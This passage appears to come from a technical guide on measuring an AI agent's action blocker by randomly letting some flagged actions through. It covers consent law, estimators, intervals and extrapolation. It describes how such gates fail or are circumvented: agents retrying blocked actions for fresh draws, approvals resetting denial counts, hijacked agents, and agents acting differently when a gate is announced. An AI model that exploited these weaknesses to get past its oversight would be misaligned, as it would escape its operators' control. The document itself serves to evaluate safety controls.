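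Before people consent, Article 61 requires the company to tell them the purpose of the test, any inconvenience, how long their part will last, their right to refuse or leave, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and whom to contact. The company also has to document the consent and give each person a copy, so a notice with an opt-out would not be enough.

Article 61 doesn't mention anything like a pass probability or when a draw happens. But the Act defines informed consent as consent given after a person has been informed of "all aspects of the testing that are relevant to the subject's decision" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*). Someone could argue that their chance of being affected is relevant. Publishing an upper limit, like the "fewer than one in ten" in the sample notice, would mostly answer that argument.

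If people who had a bad experience are the most likely to use their right to delete their data, the deletions make the system look safer than it is. The right covers personal data, so a company could probably keep an anonymous count of the outcomes.

These articles bind only providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists areas the articles cover, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. They almost certainly don't cover the shoe shop's refund agent. An agent that screens job applicants could be covered, but Article 60 applies only to tests before a system goes on the market or into service, so it offers no procedure for a holdout on a hiring agent that a company already uses.

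The July amendment widened the scope of these rules but did not change the consent conditions. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, it extends Article 60 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. It also adds Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of AI in a further group of products, now including machinery. Article 60a requires consent but omits the condition on reversing and disregarding decisions. An agent holdout should keep that condition even where the law does not require it, because undoing mistakes is one of its main protections.

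The Act lets a company test without consent only in law enforcement, and only if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. A holdout couldn't meet that standard, because it allows some harm in order to measure it.

### American rules on waiving consent

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that a federal department or agency conducts or supports. An institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research, can waive consent if it finds that a study meets five conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets out the last four, and the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* quotes the first, on minimal risk, from an older version. The table applies all five conditions to the shop's holdout.

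| Condition for a waiver | Would the holdout meet it? |
|---|---|
| The research poses no more than minimal risk | Arguably, for small losses that the shop repays |
| The researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver | Doubtful, because the shop can easily contact its customers |
| If it uses identifiable private information, it couldn't practicably do without the identifying details | Probably, because the shop has to match each refund to a customer |
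| The waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare | More likely for an early refund than for a double charge |
| Where appropriate, people get further information afterwards | Yes, through the report on each let-through action |

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The shop could argue that asking for consent ruins the study, because the harm rate among volunteers might be 14% when the true rate is 30%. This is a serious argument against requiring customers to opt in, but it doesn't justify telling them nothing, since a notice with an opt-out barely changes the result.

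A board can also alter the consent procedure instead of waiving it entirely. It could accept a notice with an opt-out in place of signed consent, and let the shop wait until after the draw to tell people when it happened. That would be close to the arrangement recommended here.

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, allows informed consent to be waived for certain minimal-risk clinical investigations, under five criteria that match those in the Common Rule. Neither rule binds an ordinary shop that pays for its own holdout. A university that studied the same holdout with federal money would have to follow the Common Rule. Some journals also expect their authors to follow it, and Facebook's researchers encountered this expectation.

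An organization that these rules don't cover has no review board, so no independent person decides whether the risk is minimal. It could ask someone who doesn't benefit from the data to answer the five questions in writing before the first draw.

### People who never agreed

A customer can accept a risk only to their own money, and the notice on the shop's website won't reach everyone else the agent's actions affect. Facebook's experiment had the same problem, since it hid some posts from readers without the consent of the friends who wrote them.

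The law may not protect such people. The AI Act requires consent from a "subject", which it defines as a person who participates in the test. Someone who merely receives an email from the agent might not count as a participant.

For a holdout, the safest rule is that an action affecting someone who hasn't seen the notice is eligible only if that person can't lose anything beyond what they have already accepted in dealing with the shop. Three cases show how this works:

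- **A parcel for a friend.** A customer orders shoes as a present, and the agent proposes to tell the friend that the parcel will arrive a day late. The message is short and fixed, but it could spoil a surprise, and no correction can fix that. The shop should exclude it and admit only messages to the person who placed the order.
- **A shared stock list.** A supplier shares a spreadsheet with several shops, and the agent wants to change a quantity in it. The shoe shop can restore the old number, but another shop may already have ordered from the wrong one. The edit is excluded. A similar edit to the shop's own list could be eligible if only its staff use the list and they have seen the notice.
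- **An order for boxes.** The agent orders $150 of shoe boxes from a supplier that takes returns for a fee. The supplier hasn't agreed to the holdout, but it has agreed to orders and returns on these terms, and the shop pays the fee. The order stays eligible.

The holdout should exclude any action if the eligibility check can't tell whom it will affect. This rules out much of what an agent does in shared files and in messages to outsiders, so the holdout will provide little evidence about harm to people who aren't customers.

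Telling an outsider afterwards doesn't make an excluded action eligible, because they still had no choice. But if the check fails and an action harms an outsider, the shop should contact that person and explain what happened, since they may not know its agent was involved.

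## What a limited holdout measures and how much data it yields

With the limits in place, the shop lets through about 14 flagged actions a month and finds out what each one cost. It can use these results to estimate how much harm its blocker prevents among the 280 eligible actions, but not among the 420 excluded ones.

### Harm prevented among eligible actions

Harm prevented is still the loss without the block minus the loss with it, now counted for each eligible action up to the end of the session. Suppose an unblocked double charge would cost a customer $155. If the agent completes the sale correctly after being blocked, the block prevents $155 of harm. If the agent instead cancels the order and the customer pays $20 more elsewhere, the block prevents $135. The figure can be negative when the blocker delays an honest customer's refund. The holdout estimates the total harm prevented over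 all 280 eligible actions.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) similarly defines harm as a worse outcome than a baseline action would have given. It separates the harm rate (how often this happens) from the harm value (how much is lost). The harm rate is difficult to measure because nobody can both run and block the same action. Suppose 84 of the 280 actions would end in a loss if they ran, and 21 would end in a loss if blocked. If those 21 are all among the 84, blocking prevents 63 losses and causes none. If there is no overlap, it prevents 84 and causes 21. The net reduction is 63 losses in both cases. A random draw can estimate that reduction without further assumptions, but it can't show which case is true.

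The blocker also stays on for everything else. If a let-through action leads the agent to propose another flagged action, that action gets its own eligibility check and draw. The holdout therefore measures the effect of lifting one block at a time. Turning the blocker off entirely could do more harm than the total suggests, because the follow-up actions would run too.

### The estimator

At a 5% pass probability, each let-through action stands for 20 eligible ones, as before. Each blocked action had a 95% chance of staying blocked, so it stands for 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. If *p* is the pass probability, the estimate is:

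harm prevented = (losses in let-through sessions ÷ *p*) − (losses in blocked sessions ÷ (1 − *p*))

Suppose that in one month 4 of the 14 let-through actions do harm and cost $336 in total. Of the 266 blocked actions, 20 still end in a loss, and those losses total $1,596. The estimate is

$336 ÷ 0.05 − $1,596 ÷ 0.95 = $6,720 − $1,680 = $5,040.

A shop that assumed every block ended the matter would credit its blocker with the full $6,720.

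The simple estimator scales up to the wrong total when the draw picks more or fewer than 14 of the 280 actions. If it picks 18, for example, multiplying by 20 gives 360 actions. The shop can avoid this by multiplying the difference between the two groups' average losses by 280. The two methods agree when the draw picks exactly 14.

The estimator also works if the pass probability differs between actions, as it does at Stripe, but small probabilities make the result unstable. Manapat reports that Stripe's measured accuracy over a rolling 90 days kept jumping. A charge let through with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 charges, so the figure moved whenever one such charge entered or left the 90-day window. The shop handles far fewer events than Stripe and gets only 14 results a month, so a flat 5% pass probability is safer.

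### How precise a year of results is

Fourteen actions a month give 168 a year. If 30% of them prove harmful, the 95% confidence interval is

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 168) = 30% ± 7 percentage points.

So the shop can estimate that between 23% and 37% of its eligible flagged actions do harm. That estimate is precise enough to show that most of these blocks are false, but not to show whether a small change to the blocker helped.

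The dollar estimate is less precise because losses differ in size as well as in number. Suppose harmful actions cost $80 on average, with a standard deviation of $50. One month's estimate of $5,040 has a margin of error of about $6,800, so the true figure could be zero. A full year's estimate is about $60,000, plus or minus $23,000. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the let-through actions, since the shop has 19 times as many blocked ones.

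The shop may also change its agent's model during the year. If it does so twice, each version will have about 56 results and an interval of 12 points either way. Pooling the results is risky because a new model may behave quite differently. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran 99 recorded sessions with a new model, which reproduced none of them.

These intervals assume that the shop fixes the length of the test in advance. If it checks every month and stops as soon as the result looks convincing, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The loss budget can also end the test early. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) derives confidence sequences for this kind of weighted data. Confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid however often the shop checks the results and whenever the test stops. They are wider than ordinary intervals, which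 is a drawback with so few results, but a holdout with a loss budget should use them.

### When a harm never appears

If none of the 168 actions leads to a chargeback fee, the rate of such fees among eligible actions could still be as high as about 1.8%, or 3 divided by 168. When *n* cases show no event and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications.

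The rule comes from finding the highest true rate at which a clean record is still plausible. If each action has a probability *q* of causing the fee, the chance of seeing no fees in 168 actions is (1 − *q*)^168. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1.8%. The shop flags 3,360 eligible actions a year, so a clean record is compatible with about 60 that would have led to a fee if allowed.

The 1.8% is an upper limit, and the shop shouldn't use it as its best estimate. If each fee costs $150, assuming 60 fees a year would credit the blocker with preventing $9,000 in annual losses from a harm that nobody has seen. Using that figure seems cautious when the shop is deciding whether to remove the blocker, but it could lead the shop to overpay for a more expensive one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can lead to bad decisions later for this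 reason. It recommends starting from what is already known, such as how often the shop's ordinary refunds lead to fees, and keeping the whole range of uncertainty in the calculation.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem either. Manapat suggests estimating error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded results, which works well with millions of charges. But if none of the 168 results includes a fee, no resample will include one, and the error bars will have zero width.

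### Changing the pass probability or the cap

The table shows what the shop would get from a year under different settings, assuming that 30% of let-through actions do harm, that lowering the cap to $50 would leave 120 eligible actions a month, and that raising it to $1,000 would give 300. The loss budget changes in proportion to the most that an average month's let-through actions could lose, so the safety margin stays the same as with the original $5,000 budget.

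| Pass probability | Dollar cap | Let through in a year | 95% interval around 30% | Upper limit for a harm never seen | Quarterly loss budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | 34 | ±15 points | 8.9% | $1,000 |
| 5% | $50 | 72 | ±11 points | 4.2% | $540 |
| 5% | $200 | 168 | ±7 points | 1.8% | $5,000 |
| 5% | $1,000 | 180 | ±7 points | 1.7% | $27,000 |
| 10% | $200 | 336 | ±5 points | 0.9% | $10,000 |
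| 25% | $200 | 840 | ±3 points | 0.4% | $25,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many results. Raising the pass probability is a much better way to get them than raising the cap, because raising the cap to $1,000 multiplies the budget by more than five and adds only 12 results a year.

The shop would raise the cap to learn about larger actions, but it wouldn't learn much about those from 12 results either. If 30% of those actions did harm, the interval would extend about 26 percentage points either way. A pass probability of 10% or more would also break the promise in the shop's notice to let through "fewer than one in ten", so the shop would have to tell its customers first.

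A company that ran the same holdout across 1,000 similar shops would get 168,000 results a year, enough to estimate the harm rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. One small shop would get about 168 results a year, enough for only a rough estimate of its overall harm rate.

### What happens after a refusal

An agent usually keeps working after a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of the cases where Auto-review denies an action. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds another way after a false block. Finding alternatives makes the agents more useful, but an alternative might also do harm. For example, after the shop's blocker stops a double charge, the agent might create a new order and charge the customer for that instead.

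The shop can't learn what happens after a refusal by studying sessions where every action ran. Two agents could behave identically until they are blocked, and then one stops while the other tries something worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows mathematically that once blocking affects what an agent proposes next, records of unblocked sessions may not be enough to determine how safe the system is with blocking.

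Zhao and colleagues measured how large the resulting error can be. They recorded 7,200 sessions in which an agent ran commands in a test environment with nothing blocked, and counted a session as harmful if the agent broke a written policy. They then ran the agent live with two gates that refused risky commands but let the agent try again. The milder gate refused commands in 14% of sessions and the stricter one in 41%.

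| | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions with no gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Prediction if every refusal ended the session | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harmful sessions with the gate running live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

If we assume that each refusal ends the session, the milder gate appears to reduce the share of harmful sessions by 10 percentage points, when it really reduced it by about 5.7. For the stricter gate, the figures are 24.4 and 17.9. This error would have changed whether the milder gate passed the limit of 25% harmful sessions that Zhao and colleagues had set, because the gate was predicted to meet the limit but failed to when they ran it live. The agents came from one family of models and weren't trying to evade the gates, so the size of the error could be quite different elsewhere.

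Some gates may prevent no measurable harm. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service sessions for an airline and a retailer. Without gates, agents made forbidden database changes in 11.1% of sessions, and adding gates did not significantly reduce that rate. In the sessions Im traced, the summary given to the gates left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests.

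Blocks can also prevent useful work. Reviewers of *AgentGuard* (2026), a guardrail for coding agents, found that in 55 of 300 guarded runs the agent failed to finish harmless work it could have done. The shop should count such failures as losses in the blocked group when they harm a customer, such as one who never gets a refund they were owed.

For these reasons the shop has to follow both groups to the end of the session and then until the losses are known. Letting an action through can also change the rest of the session. In Codex, according to OpenAI, any approval resets the count of consecutive denials that ends the agent's turn, so a let-through action could keep the agent going when a denial would have stopped it. It could also make the blocker more lenient. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes wrongly treats an earlier approval of a similar action in the session as consent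 for the current one. Any harm that follows counts toward the let-through action's result.

The estimate should leave out harm that happened before the draw. If a customer had already lost $155 when the agent proposed the flagged refund, neither running nor blocking the refund could change that. Such losses would balance out over many sessions because of the draw, but in a single month the estimator would count this one as $3,100. The shop should record when each loss occurred so that it can exclude those from before the draw.

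The holdout should also measure loss per flagged action, not per step. *G-CARB* (2026), which proposes a way to limit an agent's harm over a whole session, counts harm once it has occurred, even if the agent later recovers, and contrasts this with dividing by the number of steps. A session with one harmful step in ten has a rate of 10% per step. If the agent also looks up 90 stock levels, the rate drops to 1%, although the customer has lost the same amount.

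### One draw for each intended action

If each retry got a fresh 5% draw, the chance that a repeated action eventually runs would grow quickly:

| Attempts | Chance that one gets through | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | The intended pass probability |
| 3 | 14% | Blocks in a row that pause auto mode or end a Codex turn |
| 10 | 40% | Denials within 50 reviews that end a Codex turn |
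| 20 | 64% | Blocks in a session that pause auto mode |

This distorts the result most when the agent retries harmful actions more often than harmless ones. Suppose it tries each of the 84 harmful actions three times and each of the 196 harmless ones once. About 12 harmful and 10 harmless actions would run in an average month, so the shop would measure a harm rate of 55% when the true rate is 30%. If it counted each harmful action that ran as 20, it would estimate about 240 harmful actions, nearly three times the actual 84. The shop would also pay for about 22 let-through actions when it had planned for 14.

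It could repair the estimate by ignoring every action that got through on a later attempt, but it would already have paid for the losses. A better rule is to make one draw for each session and intended action:

1. When the blocker first flags an eligible action, the software records the session, what the action affects and what it would do, for example "refund on order 1182".
2. It makes one draw and saves the result.
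3. Every later attempt at the same thing gets the saved result, even if the agent uses another tool or changes the amount.
4. A pass covers one completed refund. If the agent then tries to refund the same order again, the blocker stops it.

The hard part is deciding what counts as the same intended action. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers only the exact action that Auto-review denied. That rule is sensible for an override but too narrow for a draw, because an agent that changed a $40 refund to $39 would get another draw. Describing the action by its effect prevents this.

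One draw per session, which Manapat recommends for card payments, would be too broad for an agent. A payment session covers one purchase, but an agent might handle thirty orders in an afternoon. If that draw let the session through, every eligible flagged action in it would run, and the losses could total far more than $200.

A customer can also come back the next day and ask again. If each request gets a new draw, a customer who asks once a day for seven days has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop should therefore keep the saved result for anything with an order number until the order is closed.

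Several let-through actions from one session may still share a cause, such as the agent misreading the returns policy. They then provide less information than the same number of unrelated actions. If the 168 results came in identical pairs, the shop would have only 84 independent results, and the interval would widen from 7 points to about 10. The shop should therefore count each session as one result when it calculates its intervals.

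### Late, missing and wrong labels

A harm label is the shop's record of whether an action did harm, and it often arrives late. Stripe waits 60 days before using charges to train or test its fraud model, because cardholders can take weeks to dispute a payment. If the shop labeled its refunds after 14 days, when only half the harmful ones are recognizable, it would measure a harm rate of 15%. It should wait the full 30 days for both allowed and blocked actions.

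Some labels will be missing. Suppose 12 of the 168 results stay unknown because parcels were lost or customers didn't answer, and 47 of the other 156 actions did harm. The harm rate is then between 28%, if none of the unknown 12 did harm, and 35%, if all of them did. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of worst-case bounds for sessions they can't classify from their records. Running the holdout for longer wouldn't narrow this range if the same share of labels went missing, so the shop should report it alongside the interval for chance. Ignoring the unknown cases would be a mistake, because a customer who kept the shoes has a good reason not to answer.

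Missing labels weaken claims about harms that never appeared the most. If one unknown result turned out to be such a harm, the upper limit on that harm's rate would rise from 1.8% to about 2.8%.

A label can also be wrong, especially if a language model assigns it. In Im's sessions, human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change. A language model that read the conversations passed 10 or 11 of these cases, and a stronger model passed 6. The weaker model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a session twice, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy. When given the company's policy, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct sessions.

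A simple rule caught all 11 without any model. It checked whether the task called for a database change and whether one had been made, and flagged any mismatch. The rule required the right answer in advance, which a real shop often won't have. But the shop does record whether the shoes came back and how many times it charged a card, and it should base its labels on these records wherever it can.

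A person can investigate 14 let-through actions a month, but checking 266 blocked ones is much more work, so the shop might have a model label the blocked group. If the model missed harms that a person would have found, blocking would look safer than it is. Having the same person check a random sample of, say, 30 blocked sessions would be less precise than labeling all 266, but it would judge both groups by the same standard.

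### Actions that affect other sessions

The comparison assumes that letting one action through doesn't change what happens in other sessions. Refunds mostly satisfy this, but changes to shared records often don't. Suppose the agent raises the stock count for a pair of boots from 2 to 20, and the random draw lets the edit through. Over the next week, other sessions sell boots that the shop doesn't have. Those losses would be recorded under other customers' orders, some of which could be in the blocked group, so the edit would look harmless and blocking would look worse than it is.

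Zhao and colleagues tested how much an agent's behavior depends on what an earlier agent left behind. One agent worked on a task, and a second continued in the same workspace. The second agent did harm in 11.5% of these runs, compared with 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace. Records left by an earlier agent can therefore change the harm rate considerably, and in this case testing the agent alone overstated it.

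An agent that keeps notes between sessions creates a similar problem. If a refund is let through and the agent notes that the shop pays before shoes come back, it may propose more such refunds to all customers. The shop should keep let-through actions out of the agent's long-term memory, or at least compare how many refunds the blocker flags before and after the holdout starts.

For shared records, the shop could make one draw per product instead of one per action. All flagged edits to the boots in a given month would then either run or stay blocked, and the shop would add up every loss involving the boots. But this yields very few results. If 40 flagged edits a month concern 10 products, a 5% draw lets through the edits to one product every two months on average, or six a year. If two of the six led to harm, the 95% interval for the harm rate would run from 4% to 78%. A shop of this size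 should leave such edits out of the draw and state that its estimate doesn't cover them.

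## What must be assumed to carry results from capped actions to irreversible ones

By letting some flagged refunds and small orders through for a year, the shop can learn that about 30% of its eligible flagged actions do harm. It would much rather know the figure for the 420 actions a month that it excludes, which include every flagged action that nobody could undo, such as deleting a production database. The draw never lets any excluded action run, so the shop has to make an assumption to apply the 30% to them.

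### Why reweighting can't fill the gap

The estimator divides the loss from each let-through action by that action's pass probability. This works even with a pass probability as low as Stripe's 1 in 10,000, given enough charges. But an excluded action has a pass probability of zero, so the shop records no loss for it and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers who use data from one decision rule to evaluate another call this problem deficient support, as in the title of *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020).

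Collecting more data from eligible actions wouldn't help the shop learn about the 420 excluded ones. After ten years it would have 1,680 results from eligible actions and still none from excluded ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this kind of gap an identification problem, which remains however large the sample, and distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. The margin of 7 percentage points around the shop's 30% is imprecision, so more data would narrow it.

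The 14 actions that run are chosen at random from the 280 eligible ones, so they differ from the other 266 only by chance. But the eligibility check excluded another 420 because of their size, their permanence or the kind of harm they could do, and any of these could make their outcomes different. The few actions that should have been excluded but run by mistake can't represent the rest, because they looked mild enough to pass the check.

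### Two worlds with identical results

Suppose each harmful excluded action would cost $50,000 and nothing further happens after a block. The table shows one month in two possible worlds.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 420 excluded actions that would do harm | 30% | 2% |
| Harm prevented among excluded actions | 126 × $50,000 = $6.3 million | 8.4 × $50,000 = $420,000 |
| Harm prevented among the 280 eligible actions | $6,720 | $6,720 |
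| Average holdout result | 14 let through, 30% harmful | 14 let through, 30% harmful |

The shop gets the same data in both worlds, although the blocker is worth 15 times as much in World A. The holdout covers only the eligible actions, which account for 0.1% of the harm prevented in World A and 1.6% in World B. A blocker can also be valuable when nearly all its blocks are wrong. In World B, 98% of the excluded flags are false blocks, but stopping the other 2% prevents about 62 times as much harm as all the blocks on eligible actions.

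The shop can make some decisions without knowing the total. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) works out when data are enough to compare two ways of choosing an agent's tools. If both choose the same unobserved action, its unknown value cancels out of the comparison. Similarly, suppose the shop considers a new blocker that is more lenient on refunds under $50 but still stops all 420 excluded actions. The unknown amount, whether $6.3 million or $420,000, is the same with either blocker, so the shop can use the holdout to choose between them.

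But the unknown no longer cancels out if the new blocker would allow even ten of the 420 actions. If those ten were typical, allowing them would cost $150,000 a month in World A and $10,000 in World B.

### How often the blocker is right

To apply its results to the actions it excluded, the shop would have to assume that three things are the same for those actions: the share of flags that are correct, the harm done when a flagged action runs, and what the agent does after a refusal.

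The best reason to expect the share of correct flags to carry over to irreversible actions is that the same model judges every action with the same instructions. If it often makes mistakes because it doesn't have access to an order's status, it will make them on a $30,000 order as well as a $40 refund.

The best reason to doubt that flags are false equally often on capped and irreversible actions is that irreversibility is itself a ground for flagging. Consider a blocker that stops any action with an expected loss above $10. It would stop a $40 refund only if the chance of a total loss were over 25%, but it would stop a $50,000 deletion if that chance were over 0.02%. Even when working as intended, this blocker would have a far larger share of false flags on irreversible actions than on refunds. Real blockers don't calculate expected losses this way, but a rule that makes them stricter about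 mass deletion has a similar effect.

Attackers have the opposite effect, because they choose the size of an action. A thief who has taken over the shop's agent would rather redirect an $18,000 supplier payment than collect a $40 refund, so flags on large payments might be right more often than flags on small ones. A thief who has read the shop's notice might instead ask for $199 to get into the draw. The harm rate on each side of the cap then depends partly on where the shop set the cap. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the shop can't tell whether 30% is too high or too low for the excluded actions.

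### How much a flagged action costs if it runs

For some purchases, the loss plausibly grows in proportion to the price. If suppliers keep 20% of the price when they take back an unwanted order, the shop loses $30 on a $150 order and $6,000 on a $30,000 order. The shop could check the 20% figure on small orders and apply it to large ones with some confidence, provided the suppliers offer the same terms on both.

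That reasoning fails for actions nobody can undo. The average loss in the holdout is only $80 partly because the limits exclude costlier actions. A $50,000 loss may come about in a completely different way. If the shop loses its customer database, the damage depends on how many customers leave and whether an old backup exists, and refunds provide no evidence about either.

Large actions can also do less harm than their size suggests, because people notice them. A supplier that normally gets $2,000 orders from the shop might call before shipping $30,000 of stock.

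The loss is fixed at $50,000 in both worlds above, which understates the uncertainty. In World A, the blocker would prevent $630,000 in losses a month if the average loss were $5,000, and $63 million if it were $500,000.

### What the agent does after a block

Although an agent may well react to all refusals in much the same way, since it gets the same kind of message each time, its alternatives depend on which action was blocked. If the blocker stops an early refund, the agent can wait for the shoes to be returned. If the blocker stops a database deletion, there may be no milder way to do the job, and an agent that keeps trying might delete the tables one at a time. A hijacked agent has even more reason to keep trying.

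Agents can also react to what they know about the check. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the share of aborted sessions was higher than predicted from their records of unannounced sessions. An agent could likewise behave differently when it recognizes a high-stakes action than when it handles a $40 refund.

The shop can observe this instead of assuming it. The blocker stops every excluded action, so each month the shop can see what the agent did next in 420 sessions. If three of them still end in a $50,000 loss, the shop subtracts $150,000, which leaves $6.15 million prevented in World A and $270,000 in World B. The shop also needs to know how much harm the 420 blocked actions would have done if they had run, but it can't observe that. That harm depends on the share of correct flags and the size of the loss.

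### Worst-case bounds

One honest way to deal with the missing half is to calculate how much it could matter. Manski does this by splitting a population into the part with known outcomes and the part without. For the shop's 700 flagged actions, 40% are eligible and 60% excluded, so:

overall harm rate = 0.4 × (rate among eligible) + 0.6 × (rate among excluded)

The rate among eligible actions is 30%, and the rate among excluded actions could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate therefore lies between 12% and 72%. That range is 60 points wide because 60% of the flags are excluded. Allowing for chance in one year's results widens it to between 9% and 75%. Ten years of results would narrow it to about 11% to 73%, and no amount of data could narrow it further than 12% to 72%.

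An upper bound in dollars also requires a known maximum loss per action. If no excluded action could cause a loss of more than $50,000, blocking all 420 prevents at most $21 million in losses.

Bounds like these can be correct but too wide to settle a decision. Using only records of unblocked sessions, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the share of harmful sessions would be between 24.4% and 34.5% with the milder of their two gates, and between 10.0% and 45.1% with the stricter one. The live results fell inside these ranges, but both ranges included the 25% limit, so the records couldn't show whether either gate met it.

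The shop can narrow its range by assuming more:

| Assumed harm rate among the 420 | Harm rate among all 700 | Harm prevented among excluded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 12% to 72% | $0 to $21 million |
| Between 2% and 30% | 13% to 30% | $420,000 to $6.3 million |
| Exactly 30%, as among eligible actions | 30% | $6.3 million |

Each row gives a more precise but less believable answer than the one before. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also points out that people can keep an assumption indefinitely if the data can't contradict it. For example, a company selling the blocker could insist on 30% and a critic on 2%, and the holdout would never prove either wrong.

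Another possible assumption is that similar actions have similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses this kind of smoothness assumption to tighten the bounds. Suppose the harm rate is 30% at $200 and can change by at most 5 percentage points each time the amount doubles. The rate at $400 must then be between 25% and 35%, a useful range. But $30,000 is more than seven doublings away, so the rate there could be anything from 0% to 66%. The 5-point limit is also an assumption, because the shop has no results above $200 to check it against.

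A range is often enough for choosing between two options. If blocking the 420 costs the shop $100,000 a month in delayed work, the blocker is worth keeping in both World A and World B. Many people would still rather have a single number. When Manski first presented his ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." That is true of a client who has to enter one figure in a budget.

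If the delays cost $1 million a month, the better choice depends on which world the shop is in. Keeping the blocker would waste $580,000 in World B, and removing it would lose $5.3 million in World A. Manski favors minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Under this rule, the shop would keep the blocker.

### Conditions for transporting a result

Medical researchers often want to apply the results of a trial in one place to people somewhere else. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is valid. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles results, weighted by each age group's share of New York's population.

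The shop could try the same with new and long-standing customers. Suppose half of its eligible actions come from new customers, with a harm rate of 50%, and half from long-standing ones, with a rate of 10%. That gives the overall 30%. If only 20% of the excluded actions come from new customers, the transported rate is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%,

or about $3.8 million in harm prevented a month.

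To check whether such a calculation is valid, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and add a marker pointing to everything that might work differently in the two populations. In the trial, the marker points only to age, so reweighting by age is enough. In the shop's diagram, an arrow runs from customer history to harm, and the marker for "excluded" points to customer history because the mix of customers differs. The marker must also point directly to harm, because whether anyone can undo an action affects how much harm it does. The 18% therefore follows only if the shop removes this second arrow by assuming that irreversibility makes no difference.

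Customer history may also mean different things in the two groups. Pearl and Bareinboim show that reweighting can fail when a study records a stand-in for the real cause, such as language skills instead of age. Account age is likewise only a stand-in for a customer's honesty. If thieves break into old accounts to make their largest requests, the 10% rate won't hold for excluded actions. Account age is also irrelevant to a $30,000 stock order, which involves no customer.

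Their method is for natural differences between populations. They treat a split created by selection rules, like the shop's, as a separate problem called sampling selection bias. The diagram is still a good way to make the shop state which differences it assumes don't exist.

Reweighting also fails when the study left out a whole group. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) give an example much like the holdout. They took a trial that compared two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and one offering walk-in tests, and removed all the women. Among the 1,016 men left, 53% of those offered kits got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in tests. They then tried to predict the difference in testing rates for a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women, a share close to the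 60% of the shop's flags that are excluded.

They compared three options:

- **Answer only for men.** The answer is sound, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. For the shop, this means reporting results for eligible actions only.
- **Ignore gender.** The men's results then stand in for the women's, just as the 30% would stand in for the excluded actions.
- **Model the missing group.** Outside knowledge supplies an estimate for women, with a range of uncertainty.

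Zivich and colleagues prefer the model, and rightly point out that ignoring gender is also a model, one that assumes no difference between men and women. Their model recovered the right answer when they gave it accurate outside information, but that information came from the full trial, which included the women. The shop has no held-back results for irreversible actions, so it would depend on the quality of its outside evidence, including any simulation. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) takes a similar approach when the missing group is one part of a scale, such as orders above a dollar cap, and it also needs a model for the part with no data.

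### Extrapolating past a cutoff

The dollar cap resembles a school's admission cutoff. Boston's selective public schools rank applicants by test scores and grades, and admit those above a certain rank. Comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it shows how admission affects students near the cutoff. Rokkanen (2015) writes in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* that "nothing can be said" about students far from the cutoff without stronger assumptions.

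Angrist and Rokkanen (2012), in *Wanna Get Away?*, tried two ways of estimating effects for students further from the cutoff. They first fitted curves to students' math scores on each side of the cutoff and extended them. This worked badly. For students 15 percentile points above the cutoff at Boston Latin, the most selective school, the estimated effect changed sign when they replaced a quadratic curve with a cubic one.

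The shop would have the same problem. Suppose the actions it lets through do harm 26% of the time at around $50 and 34% of the time at around $150. A straight line and at least two curves fit both points exactly, but they give very different results for larger amounts. The line rises 8 percentage points for every $100 and passes 100% before the amount reaches $1,000. A curve that rises 8 points each time the amount triples gives about 73% at $30,000, and one that levels off at $150 gives 34%.

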